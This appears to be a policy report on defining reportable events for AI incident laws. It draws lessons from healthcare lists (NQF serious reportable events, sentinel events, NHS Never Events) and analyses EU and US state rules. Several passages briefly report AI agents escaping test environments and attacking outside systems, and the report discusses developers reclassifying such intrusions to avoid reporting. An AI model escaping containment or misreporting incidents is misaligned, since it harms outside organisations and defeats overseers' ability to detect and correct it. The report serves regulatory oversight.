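# Lessons from healthcare's lists of reportable events for AI incident reporting laws

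## What a reporting duty is for and what its definition must settle

A reporting duty obliges an organisation to tell an authority about certain events. Hospitals in many US states have had such duties since the 1980s and 1990s. The European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois set similar duties for companies that develop AI. The state AI laws cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these duties depend on the definition of a reportable event. A hospital or developer that can classify an event as outside the definition does not have to report it, however short the deadline or large the fine.

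### Two aims that pull apart

An authority can use reports to hold an organisation to account for serious harm and to learn how the harm came about, so that others can prevent a repeat. The best-known statement of the difference between these aims is in *To Err Is Human* (2000), written by an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. The committee estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals, according to *IOM calls for new agency, mandatory reporting*, an article from the time. It thought the two aims were compatible in principle but "difficult to satisfy simultaneously".

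An authority that can fine a hospital, or publish what went wrong there, needs reportable events that are serious and hard to dispute. It also needs them to be few, because each report costs the hospital money to prepare and the authority money to investigate. Deaths and severe injuries suit this purpose because, as the committee put it, they are "easy to identify and hard to conceal".

Preventing the next death requires almost the opposite. The committee depicted medical errors as a triangle, with those that kill or seriously injure at the tip and a much larger number that do little or no harm below. Many of the less harmful errors are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and they may be early signs of a weakness that later kills someone. A hospital that studies only the errors at the tip has few cases to learn from, and learns from them only after patients have been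 badly hurt.

People also have to feel safe reporting harmless incidents. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of hazards and near misses, began under the Federal Aviation Administration but moved to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to their regulator. When the committee did its work, the system was receiving over 30,000 reports a year on a budget of about $2 million.

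So the committee recommended two separate kinds of system. Every hospital would have to send its state standardised reports of a defined list of adverse events that ended in death or serious harm, and the public would see the results. Everything lower in the triangle would go to voluntary, confidential systems, with legal protection so that plaintiffs could not demand the reports in court. The committee did not propose a single national voluntary system on the aviation model, because it feared the volume of reports and doubted that any one group could have the expertise to analyse drug errors, surgical errors and equipment faults.

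This was expert judgement more than a tested result. The committee interviewed 13 states about their programmes and noted that few, if any, state strategies had been rigorously evaluated. The interviews do support the worry about mixing aims. The states investigated individual cases, but few pooled their reports to look for trends, and many blamed a lack of resources.

The AI laws combine both aims in one duty. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) names early detection of risks and accountability as purposes of the EU rule. California's law, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), combines penalties of up to $1 million with yearly public summaries of anonymised incidents. One definition therefore has to serve both investigators and analysts, and California's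 covers mainly the most serious events. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported calls to lower the reporting threshold after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. A lower threshold would bring in more incidents to learn from, but it would also expose developers to penalties over events that hurt nobody, and the committee expected people to stop volunteering information under those conditions.

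### Lists, thresholds and mixtures

A definition can take the form of an event list, which names each reportable event. The English National Health Service has kept one since 2009. It lists Never Events, which the NHS defines as incidents that are wholly preventable where national safeguards are in place. The list in NHS England's 2024 consultation on the scheme includes wrong-site surgery and falls from poorly restricted windows.

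A definition can instead set a severity threshold, a level of harm that an event must reach whatever kind of event it is. The Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, does this in its general definition of a sentinel event: a patient safety event that reaches a patient and causes death, severe harm or permanent harm. (Hospitals report these to the Commission voluntarily, but it expects them to investigate every one.)

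Some definitions require harm for certain events but not for others. The National Quality Forum, a US non-profit that sets healthcare standards by consensus, publishes a list of serious reportable events (SREs), and more than 30 states use all or part of it in their reporting programmes. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) gives the current version, which has 28 events. Nineteen of them, such as falls and medication errors, count only if they seriously harm a patient. The other nine, such as wrong-site surgery, are outcome-independent events, which are reportable whether or not anyone was harmed.

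Whether a law uses a list of events or a severity threshold changes which events an authority hears about. Suppose a surgeon opens the wrong knee, notices, and closes the cut with no lasting damage. That is a serious reportable event (SRE), but a severity threshold alone would miss it. If a patient died from a failure that no committee had thought to list, the threshold would cover the death and the list would not.

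### The parts of a definition

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded California's law, lists four things any reporting system must specify: which events to report, what information to give about them, who reports, and who receives the reports. Defining the reportable events alone takes at least seven decisions.

1. The trigger is the kind of occurrence that starts the duty, such as an operation on the wrong patient or a developer's loss of control over a model. The drafter also has to say what counts as one event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list it as an open question whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many.
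2. Severity is the level of harm required, if any. An earlier version of New York's law put it at death or serious injury to 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, before the state took over California's definition.
3. The causal link is the connection that must hold between the organisation's activity and the harm. The EU accepts an indirect one. In hospitals the question is whether the treatment or the disease hurt the patient, and whether anyone made an error. Mandatory systems generally ask for all serious adverse events, whatever the cause, and the Institute of Medicine noted that only careful analysis afterwards picks out the ones due to error.
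4. An exclusion clause takes an otherwise reportable event out of the duty. The sentinel event definition leaves out harm that comes mainly from the natural course of an illness. California leaves out deception by a model during a test designed to elicit it.
5. Someone has to decide whether the event fits the words, and in the first instance that is usually the organisation that would have to report it. Outsiders can sometimes reopen the question. Under the Joint Commission's original scheme of 1996, the Commission might learn of an unreported event from the press, a patient or an employee, and the hospital then had to produce an analysis of its causes anyway.
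6. The clock sets how long the organisation has, and from what moment. California allows 15 days from discovery, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In November 2026 a panel advising the governor proposed cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A clock that short would often force a developer to classify an event before it knows the cause.
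7. Last comes the fate of below-threshold events, meaning every safety event, near misses included, that the duty does not reach. The law can ignore them or invite voluntary reports. It can also copy US workplace safety rules, under which most employers with more than ten staff keep a standard log of injuries and illnesses, show it to inspectors, and send it in only if the government samples them.

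These decisions interact, so comparing two laws by their harm thresholds alone can mislead. A law with a low threshold and broad exclusions may lead to fewer reports than one with a high threshold and no exclusions.

### Gaming, disagreement and failure to detect

Gaming means describing or classifying an event that has occurred so that it does not count as reportable. It would often take the form of reclassification, which means changing an event's recorded severity, cause or type in a way that changes whether it is reportable. For example, a hospital might attribute a fracture to brittle bones when the patient had fallen out of bed, or a developer might log a model's intrusion into an outside server as a fault in the test set-up.

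Either of those classifications might also be sincere. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, a US workshop document on medical error, records physicians' concern that errors are hard to define because medicine cannot always be standardised. Sidhu and colleagues likewise say that reasonable people may classify the same AI incident differently. After ten investigations, England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch concluded that some of the NHS's listed Never Events were not wholly preventable and so did not meet the NHS's own definition. A hospital could therefore reasonably have hesitated to call a retained swab a Never Event.

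Some events go unnoticed. Doctors can easily miss a drug reaction that appears long after the dose. The Institute of Medicine reported that organisations trained to recognise events report more of them. AI developers have automated monitors, but these miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

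An authority that receives few reports cannot tell from the number alone whether incidents are rare, whether organisations are failing to report through confusion or ignorance, or whether they are knowingly breaking the law. Colorado's hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. The hospitals are very unlikely to have become sixty times more dangerous, so many early incidents probably went unreported. The figures do not show how much of that silence was concealment and how much was confusion or ignorance.

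Drafters need this distinction because the remedies differ. Clearer wording and worked examples reduce honest disagreement but do little to stop an organisation that understands the definition and deliberately misclassifies events. Gaming calls for someone outside the organisation to check its classifications, and undetected events call for better monitoring. Intent is hard to prove in a single case, so patterns across cases are better evidence of gaming. For example, if a state began fining hospitals for serious falls and the recorded severity of falls dropped just afterwards while hip fractures stayed level, regulators would have reason to suspect gaming.

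### Where hospitals and AI developers differ

Healthcare's experience applies best to AI where it concerns organisations that, like AI developers, classify their own failures and face consequences for how they classify them. It applies much less well where it depends on numbers.

There is no AI incident record yet to compare with healthcare's, because only a few companies train models above the computing threshold in the state laws and California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. In healthcare, the Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes. Two large studies that the Institute of Medicine relied on found adverse events in 2.9 and 3.7 percent of hospitalisations. The English NHS records around 2.4 million patient safety incidents a year, of which about 400 are Never Events.

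The Institute of Medicine observed that a serious error may look like bad luck in the one hospital where it happens but show up as a trend once many hospitals pool their reports. This is one of the main arguments for reporting, but it is weaker for AI because a handful of developers may never produce enough similar cases to reveal a trend. They can still learn by studying single events closely. The aviation reporting system sometimes issues an alert after one report if the situation is grave enough, and the Institute's committee thought the value of a report lay in its narrative of what happened.

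Unforeseen risks are harder to deal with. The National Quality Forum's experts reviewed more than 70 candidate events to arrive at their 28, most of which were on the previous list. Nobody can yet draw up a comparable list for frontier AI with much confidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* asks for criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen risks, but also advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have buried the useful reports. I don't think a single text can do both, so much depends on the report's further advice to review the criteria often.

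A hospital error usually harms one patient, but a flaw in an AI model can appear on the same day in every product built on that model. The California report notes that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. A harmless event at one site can therefore reveal a risk at many others, which makes it riskier to leave near misses out of reporting. The closer medical parallel is a contaminated drug or a faulty device, whose maker is better placed than any one hospital to see the pattern. In the late 1990s, manufacturers submitted 90 percent of the roughly 235,000 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received each year.

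Developers also hold most of the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems. If a model misbehaves inside a company's own test environment, the only evidence may be logs that the company owns, whereas a death on a hospital ward leaves a body, a family and a medical chart.

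How rare AI events are depends on the threshold for counting them. In a November 2026 announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California's governor cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This is a politician's count in support of new legislation, but if even a fraction of those incidents occurred, AI events seem rare partly because the thresholds require death or injury.

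## How healthcare lists define a reportable event

Hospitals work with three well-known definitions of a reportable event: the National Quality Forum's serious reportable events (SREs), the Joint Commission's sentinel events and the English NHS's Never Events. All three include a list of events, but they differ in how much a hospital still has to decide after a listed event happens, such as whether the harm was bad enough or whether anyone could have prevented it. People can honestly disagree about each of these decisions, and hospitals can game them.

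### The National Quality Forum's 28 events

The Forum first published its list in 2002. The current version is dated 2025 but came out in January 2026, and the Forum updated the radiotherapy entry that May. Seven of the listed events concern surgery and other procedures, four products and devices, five patient protection, and twelve the provision of care, such as falls and medication errors.

The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum set three conditions for an event to qualify. It must be clearly tied to a patient's encounter with a healthcare provider, which can be a phone call or an email as well as a hospital stay. It must be serious, meaning that it caused a death or contributed to physical, emotional or psychological harm. Harm short of death must either need a major intervention, such as surgery, or leave the patient less able to manage daily tasks like eating and dressing. Finally,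 the event must be "largely preventable", meaning that it could likely have been avoided by means available at the time within generally accepted standards of care, and that it prompts an investigation of its causes. Hospitals do not need to be certain that an event was preventable, since it can count without being "concretely preventable", according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

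Whether a hospital has to apply these tests to a particular incident depends on the event's name. The nineteen events that require harm have the words "patient harm" in their names, and for these the hospital must find that the incident was both serious and largely preventable. The nine outcome-independent events have the words "regardless of the outcome":

- surgery or another invasive procedure at the wrong site, on the wrong patient, or of the wrong kind
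- an item unintentionally left inside a patient after a procedure
- assisted reproduction with the wrong donor's sperm or egg
- an unapproved or unscreened object in an MRI scanner room
- radiotherapy to the wrong patient or body region, by the wrong procedure, or at the wrong dose
- fire, or unexpected smoke, heat or flashes, from equipment during care
- release of a patient who lacks decision-making capacity to an unauthorised person
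- suicide or attempted suicide during care or within seven days of discharge
- sexual abuse or assault on the premises

The Forum's experts judged the severity and preventability of these nine events when they wrote the list, so a hospital only has to establish that the event took place. They reasoned that any occurrence points to a weakness that could seriously harm someone and that accepted standards of care can prevent. A speaker in the Joint Commission's webinar on the new list, *Aligning Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), explained that the names in the 2011 edition were less consistent and that some didn't indicate the level of harm required.

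### Classifying an object in the MRI room

The magnet in an MRI scanner stays on between scans. It can turn a metal tool into a projectile, move a clip inside a patient's skull or make a pacemaker malfunction. Hospitals therefore divide the area around the scanner into four zones, from Zone I, which is open to the public, to Zone IV, the scanner room. The reportable event occurs when an object that staff have not properly screened and approved crosses the doorway from Zone III into Zone IV.

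Suppose a contractor carries a spanner into the scanner room one evening, finds nobody there and carries it out again. The reviewer, the health professional who classifies events, works through three prompts in the official guidance.

1. Was the event tied to a patient encounter? Preparing the room for a scan counts as part of an encounter. An empty room in the evening might not, but the risk is so high that reviewers should report the event even without a direct tie to a patient. The entry covers staff, visitors and vendors as well.
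2. Did the event take place? The spanner crossed the doorway, so it did, and nobody has to assess harm.
3. How did the hospital depart from accepted standards of care? The answer cannot take the event off the list, because the guidance treats every such entry as avoidable. The purpose of the prompt is to start an investigation, perhaps into a door that should have been locked or a contractor whom nobody had briefed.

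The contractor's visit is therefore reportable. If a patient's pacemaker malfunctions in the scanner after staff screened it, weighed the risks and approved it, the incident falls outside this entry even if the patient is hurt. Failed screening triggers the report, and a regulator could check for it in a door log or a screening form. An AI law could use a similar trigger, such as a model's first unauthorised connection to a server outside its test environment, so that the developer would not have to estimate harm before reporting.

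Even this entry is slightly inconsistent. One example in the guidance is an uncleared person entering Zone III, but by definition the event begins at the door of Zone IV.

The nine outcome-independent events include some near misses. A surgeon who marks the wrong knee but notices before the operation has nothing to report, because the guidance excludes misplaced marks. Nor does a nurse who finds a missing swab before the surgeon closes the wound, because an item counts as left behind only after closure. Yet the guidance on wrong-site surgery also calls for reports of events that staff caught before they reached the patient, and it is unclear which events those are if misplaced marks don't count. A drafter who wants near misses reported needs to specify which step has to go wrong before the duty to report begins.

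The standard of proof can also be low. A fertility clinic should report a suspected mix-up of donor sperm on evidence such as mismatched consent forms or labels, without waiting for a genetic test.

### Classifying a fall

Suppose a nurse finds an elderly patient on the floor beside his bed with a broken hip that needs surgery. The reviewer first has to decide whether this was a fall as the Forum defines it. A sudden, unintentional descent to the floor counts even if nobody saw it. If a stroke made the patient fall, the broken hip counts but the damage from the stroke does not. Falls that staff suspect were deliberate, for example to get attention, do not count.

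The connection to a patient encounter is clear for someone in a hospital bed, but the guidance has to specify what counts in other cases. It excludes a fall in the waiting area before check-in but includes one on the way to the car after discharge, unless the patient had decision-making capacity and refused help.

Severity is also easy to judge here, because the patient needs surgery. Stitches, a plaster cast or a longer hospital stay would be severe enough too, but bruises would not.

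Finally, the reviewer considers whether the fall was preventable by checking whether staff assessed the patient's risk of falling and took precautions, such as a warning sign on the door or a sitter at the bedside. If they did and he still fell, the hospital might argue that good care could not have prevented the fall, so the broken hip would not be reportable.

Whether that argument works depends on which part of the document the hospital reads. Under the general definition, an event is largely preventable if it was likely avoidable *and* prompts an investigation, so the careful hospital can leave the broken hip out. Under the guidance on falls, reviewers should consider reporting a fall if it was likely avoidable *or* prompts further analysis. The hospital should then consider a report as soon as it looks into the cause, which any competent hospital would do after a patient broke a hip.

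The severity test is similarly loose. The two organisations match "serious" to five existing harm scales to help hospitals apply the term. On one of these, an index of medication errors, temporary harm counts as serious if it required an intervention, whereas the general definition requires a major intervention. Emotional harm counts only at the top of its scale, where the effect is long-term or permanent. The suggested signs of that level include lawsuits, complaints to a regulator and contact with the media. Whether an event is classed as serious could therefore depend on whether the patient complains, as well as on how distressed they are.

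The guidance repeatedly uses the phrase "consider reporting" for the nineteen harm events, but says reviewers should report every instance of the other nine. The spanner case depended on one fact about a doorway, but for the fall the hospital had to judge intention, the limits of the encounter, severity and preventability, all concerning its own conduct.

Some of the nineteen entries reduce this burden by covering only certain patients. Harm from anaesthesia counts only if the patient was healthy or had mild disease, and harm in childbirth counts only if the pregnancy was low-risk. An underlying illness is less likely to explain harm to these patients, so reviewers have less to argue about. But these entries also exclude harm to the sickest patients, even when the hospital was at fault.

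One accident can also produce more than one report. If a nurse gives a patient too much of a sedative and he falls, the event could be both a medication error and a fall. The Forum prefers the entry closest to the outcome but accepts that reviewers may need to use several. The total number of reports under this list is therefore a count of classifications, and may be higher than the number of accidents.

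### The Joint Commission's sentinel events

The general definition of a sentinel event starts with how severe or lasting the harm is. The home care edition of the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines severe harm as a life-threatening injury that reduces a person's abilities or quality of life and needs continuous monitoring, surgery or other treatment. Permanent harm is any lasting change to a person's baseline health, however small. The definition therefore covers a slight but permanent loss of feeling in one fingertip, but not a painful injury that heals completely and never threatened the patient's life.

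Hospitals do not have to ask whether they could have prevented the event, only whether the harm came mainly from the patient's illness.

The Commission attaches a list of events that it says is not comprehensive. Some entries are examples of the general definition, such as the death of a mother during labour. Others extend the definition to events that may cause no harm. Wrong-site surgery counts whatever the outcome, and a transfusion of incompatible blood counts even if the patient has no symptoms. A few entries set numerical thresholds. Radiotherapy counts if the dose was more than 25 percent above the plan, and jaundice in a newborn counts if the level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes it, exceeds 30 milligrams per decilitre. Hospitals will find it hard to dispute a laboratory result, but a dose 24 percent above the plan does not count under the radiotherapy entry.

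Although reporting is voluntary, accredited organisations must analyse every sentinel event and write a plan to prevent another. If they report the event, they have 45 business days to do this. They must analyse an event even if they are unsure it meets the definition, so they gain little by arguing that a borderline event falls outside it. Having a sentinel event does not affect accreditation, but wilfully failing to respond to one can. However, the Commission's figures depend on which organisations choose to report, so they cannot show how common these events are.

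In January 2027 the Commission will adopt the Forum's 28 events, along with the criteria and guidance, and keep three of its own events about violence against staff. Reporting will remain voluntary. Thirteen of the 28 already match entries on the Commission's list. Of the other fifteen, the two organisations judged that thirteen already met the general harm definition. The remaining two are the use of the wrong donor's sperm or egg and the unscreened object in the scanner room, both of which count without any assessment of harm. In this comparison, a broad definition of harm already covered most of the events the experts wanted to list, and the list was needed mainly for events that might not hurt anyone.

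Some of the matching entries will also become wider. The Commission's current list includes suicides, and the new one adds attempts. The entry for sending a baby home with the wrong family will expand to cover releasing any patient without decision-making capacity to an unauthorised person.

### How states turn the list into law

The Forum is not a regulator, so hospitals must report the events on its list only where the law requires it. The states that use the list, and the District of Columbia, do so through statutes, regulations or policies. Reporting is mandatory under some of these and voluntary under others. States also change the definitions, and a state's wording prevails where it differs from the Forum's guidance.

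As a result, a new edition of the list does not by itself change what a state requires. The National Quality Forum advises hospitals in states with compulsory reporting to check their existing rules and work out which parts of the update to use. The 2011 edition covered only metallic objects in the MRI area, and only if someone was hurt. A hospital would have to report the contractor's spanner in a state that had adopted the new wording, but not in one whose rules still copied the 2011 wording. A state could avoid this lag by referring in its law to whatever list the Forum currently publishes, but a private organisation could then change what hospitals are legally required to report.

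The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum call modified definitions a significant barrier to tracking events nationally and over time. For example, if one state counts only suicides and another also counts attempts, their totals may differ even if care is equally safe in both.

Inconsistent reporting rules also burden hospitals. Jacobs (2026), in *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement*, describes surgeons working under state rules, the Joint Commission's list and internal hospital systems that did not always agree. Jacobs, a surgeon giving his own opinion, welcomes the update as "a single framework". That fairly describes what the Commission and the Forum have agreed, but it will be true of state reporting only if the states amend their rules to match.

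### England's Never Events

England's list applies to all care that the NHS funds, so one text covers the whole country. NHS Improvement's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) has four conditions for putting a type of incident on the list:

1. It is wholly preventable, because national guidance provides "strong systemic protective barriers" against it.
2. It could cause serious harm or death, although a particular incident need not have caused any.
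3. It has happened before and could happen again.
4. People can define it clearly and recognise it easily, which keeps down disputes over classification.

A connector that physically cannot attach to the wrong tube counts as a strong barrier, but a rule that one staff member must check another's work does not, because people make mistakes, especially when overloaded. The third condition limits the list to failures that have already occurred. That may be reasonable for surgery, but an AI law with the same condition could not list a kind of failure that experts expect but nobody has yet seen.

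The committee decides whether a type of event is preventable when it chooses the types, as with the Forum's nine outcome-independent events. A hospital then compares its incident with the entry. NHS Improvement's *Never Events list 2018* (2018) has sixteen types, one of them suspended, and the entries set out where they apply and which national safety alerts establish the barrier. Many also have detailed inclusions and exclusions. A fall from a window counts if the device that limits how far the window opens was already damaged, but not if the patient broke it immediately before falling.

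The preventability condition still affects individual cases, because the NHS has written it into some of the entries. One entry covers a patient who receives at least ten times the right dose of insulin because someone abbreviated the word "unit". It applies only where the hospital prescribes electronically, since the NHS concluded that the safeguards on paper prescriptions were too weak to make the error wholly preventable. This restriction follows from the definition of a Never Event, but it gives better-equipped hospitals a wider duty to report.

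NHS Improvement also worded the main condition in two ways. One passage refers to barriers that providers "should have" implemented, and another refers to barriers that they "have" implemented. Under the second wording, a hospital that ignored a national safety alert could claim that its accident was not a Never Event because the barrier was never in place. NHS England's current web page, *Never Events policy and framework*, uses "should have", which rules out that argument.

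Reporting is compulsory. A hospital must label an incident as a possible Never Event even if it is unsure, and can change the label later if it records the reason and the commissioner, the body that pays for the care, agrees. Deliberately failing to report would probably break the rules of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers. England's 2018 policy kept the duty to report but removed the option for commissioners to impose financial penalties after a Never Event, because hospitals and others had told the NHS that the penalties reinforced a culture of blame.

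The framework remains in force while NHS England develops a replacement, following a dispute over whether the listed events really are wholly preventable.

### The same accident under each definition

Sometimes a drill bit snaps during an operation and the surgeon leaves the fragment in the bone because removing it would do more damage. This is reportable under the Forum's list, whose entry on retained items covers device fragments and objects the team decides to leave in place. The NHS does not count it as a Never Event, because it excludes items that staff know are missing and cannot retrieve without greater harm.

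Under the Joint Commission's current policy, the fragment is not a sentinel event for the Commission to review, but the hospital must tell the patient and keep a record of such cases so that it can look for patterns by manufacturer, procedure or type of item. If one brand of drill bit keeps breaking, the hospital might notice even though it has reported nothing.

The lists also disagree about dentistry. Pulling the wrong tooth is an SRE, and it was also a Never Event until April 2021, when the NHS excluded it after deciding that the available safeguards could not prevent every case. That change would have reduced the recorded number of wrong-site operations in England that month even if dentists had made as many mistakes as before.

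| Definition | Trigger | Severity test | Preventability test | Recipient | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE: 19 "patient harm" events | A listed event tied to a patient encounter | Death or serious harm in the particular incident | The incident was largely preventable | State authorities, under state rules; the Joint Commission from 2027 | Varies by state; voluntary for the Joint Commission |
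| SRE: 9 "regardless of the outcome" events | A listed event takes place | None | None for the incident; experts settled it when they wrote the list | As above | As above |
| Sentinel event, until January 2027 | Harm that reaches a patient, or an event on an open-ended list | Death, severe harm or permanent harm; some listed events need none | None, but harm mainly from the patient's illness is outside the definition | Joint Commission | No, but internal analysis is |
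| Never Event | An incident that fits one of the listed types | None for the incident; the type must be capable of causing serious harm or death | The type must be wholly preventable | The NHS's national recording service | Yes |

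## How the EU and three US states define a reportable AI incident

No AI law yet has a list as specific as the National Quality Forum's. The EU AI Act defines a reportable event by the harm it leads to. California, New York and Illinois use a four-part definition, and three of the parts depend on harm. The EU's main reporting duty applies to AI systems with sensitive uses, regardless of model size, while a second EU duty and the three state laws apply only to the most powerful general-purpose models.

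### The four harms in the EU definition

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." at least one of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

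The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full current text.

The four harms have different thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, but disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers fix within hours would probably not count, even if it affected many homes. The third harm, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, has no severity threshold. Read literally, the definition could cover a system that unlawfully rejected a single job applicant because of her ethnicity.

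An incident counts as serious under the Act only if some harm occurs. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and the software gives a heart attack a low priority. If the patient dies because the ambulance came late, that is a serious incident. The Act does not require a report if a dispatcher notices the mistake and sends a crew in time, because that is a near miss.

Because the definition includes the word "indirectly", it covers this example, in which a dispatcher followed the software's bad advice and the delay allowed the heart attack to cause harm. It also covers cases in which a machine injures someone directly.

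### Which systems the main EU duty covers

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents. A provider is the company that markets a system under its own name or puts it into use, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its intended use, such as marking exams, screening job applicants, scoring credit or ranking emergency calls. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under existing EU law, which covers products such as lifts and toys.

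The Omnibus narrowed the second category. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, excludes software intended only for convenience, efficiency or better performance. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

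Several kinds of AI system are outside Article 73, or mostly outside it, even though they could kill someone:

- Cars, aircraft, trains and ships have their own EU safety laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to high-risk AI in them. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group too. The European Commission must write requirements that reflect Article 73 into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
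- Providers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under Article 73. If a diagnostic tool causes a death, the report belongs under the medical device rules.
- The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

The Act as a whole also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If a provider tests its emergency-call software on live calls, for example, an authority that learns of a serious incident can suspend the test or order changes to it.

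### How fast, and to whom

The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
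- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A provider may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline. However, it is not entirely clear when the outer time limits start to run. An incident is only "serious" under the definition if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that knows about a death but has not linked it to its software might claim it is not yet aware of a serious incident.

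The outer time limits for reporting can also run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". Article 26 helps explain this phrase. A deployer such as an ambulance service that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider at once and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 73.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For example, a company that wanted to patch the emergency-call software overnight would have to tell the authorities first if the patch might destroy evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

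Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the product, in the country where the incident occurred. The Omnibus redirected some of them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office receives reports about high-risk systems in two groups:

1. Systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system.
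2. Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the EU's Digital Services Act.

If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants built on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office. If an unrelated company built a similar tool on OpenAI's model, that company would report to a national authority, even if one flaw in that model caused both incidents. The AI Office must pass on the reports it receives, but only to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

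The first group has exceptions. National authorities still receive reports about AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and about systems from police forces, border authorities or financial institutions. The deadlines are the same whoever receives the report.

### How the Commission's draft guidance reads "serious"

The EU AI Act does not define "serious harm". Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published draft guidance on 26 September 2025, with a template for reports.

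The EU draft defines serious harm to health roughly as EU medical device law does. The definition includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body's structure or functions, a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay, and treatment needed to prevent one of these outcomes. This threshold is lower than the Joint Commission's for severe harm, which requires a life-threatening injury. A patient who spent two nights in hospital and recovered fully could count under the EU draft but would not meet the general definition of a sentinel event.

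By contrast, the draft narrows the definition for fundamental rights. It limits reportable breaches to those that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, a condition that does not appear in Article 3(49). A recruitment system that rejects applicants of one ethnicity across many vacancies would clearly be reportable, but the rejection of a single applicant because of ethnicity probably would not.

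The draft also gives examples of indirect harm. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed by the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The harm still counts as indirectly caused by the AI system, even though the doctor made the decision.

According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the consultation closed on 7 November 2025 and the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. That date has passed, but no final version seems to have appeared. Providers can use the draft to gauge how the Commission interprets the Act. However, the large-scale condition is a weak defence for a company that does not report a smaller breach, because a court would start from the Act itself.

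### When Article 73 starts to bind

Published summaries give different start dates for the EU's incident reporting duty. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date and adds that the Omnibus brought the duty forward for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Orrick, however, says the obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, and it makes no exception for incident reporting.

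On paper, the earlier date, 2 August 2026, is correct for Article 73. Article 113 applies the whole Act from that date except for the parts it lists, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out most of what their providers and deployers must do. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it. The guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

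The wording of Article 113 also explains the claim that a law meant to delay obligations brought one forward. The original text delayed the classification of AI in products, and "the corresponding obligations", until August 2027. The new text delays the classification until 2028 but no longer mentions the corresponding obligations, so the general date applies to Article 73.

Yet Article 73 has very little to apply to. It binds providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, has been postponed. Until Article 6 applies, a provider could reasonably say that it has no high-risk system.

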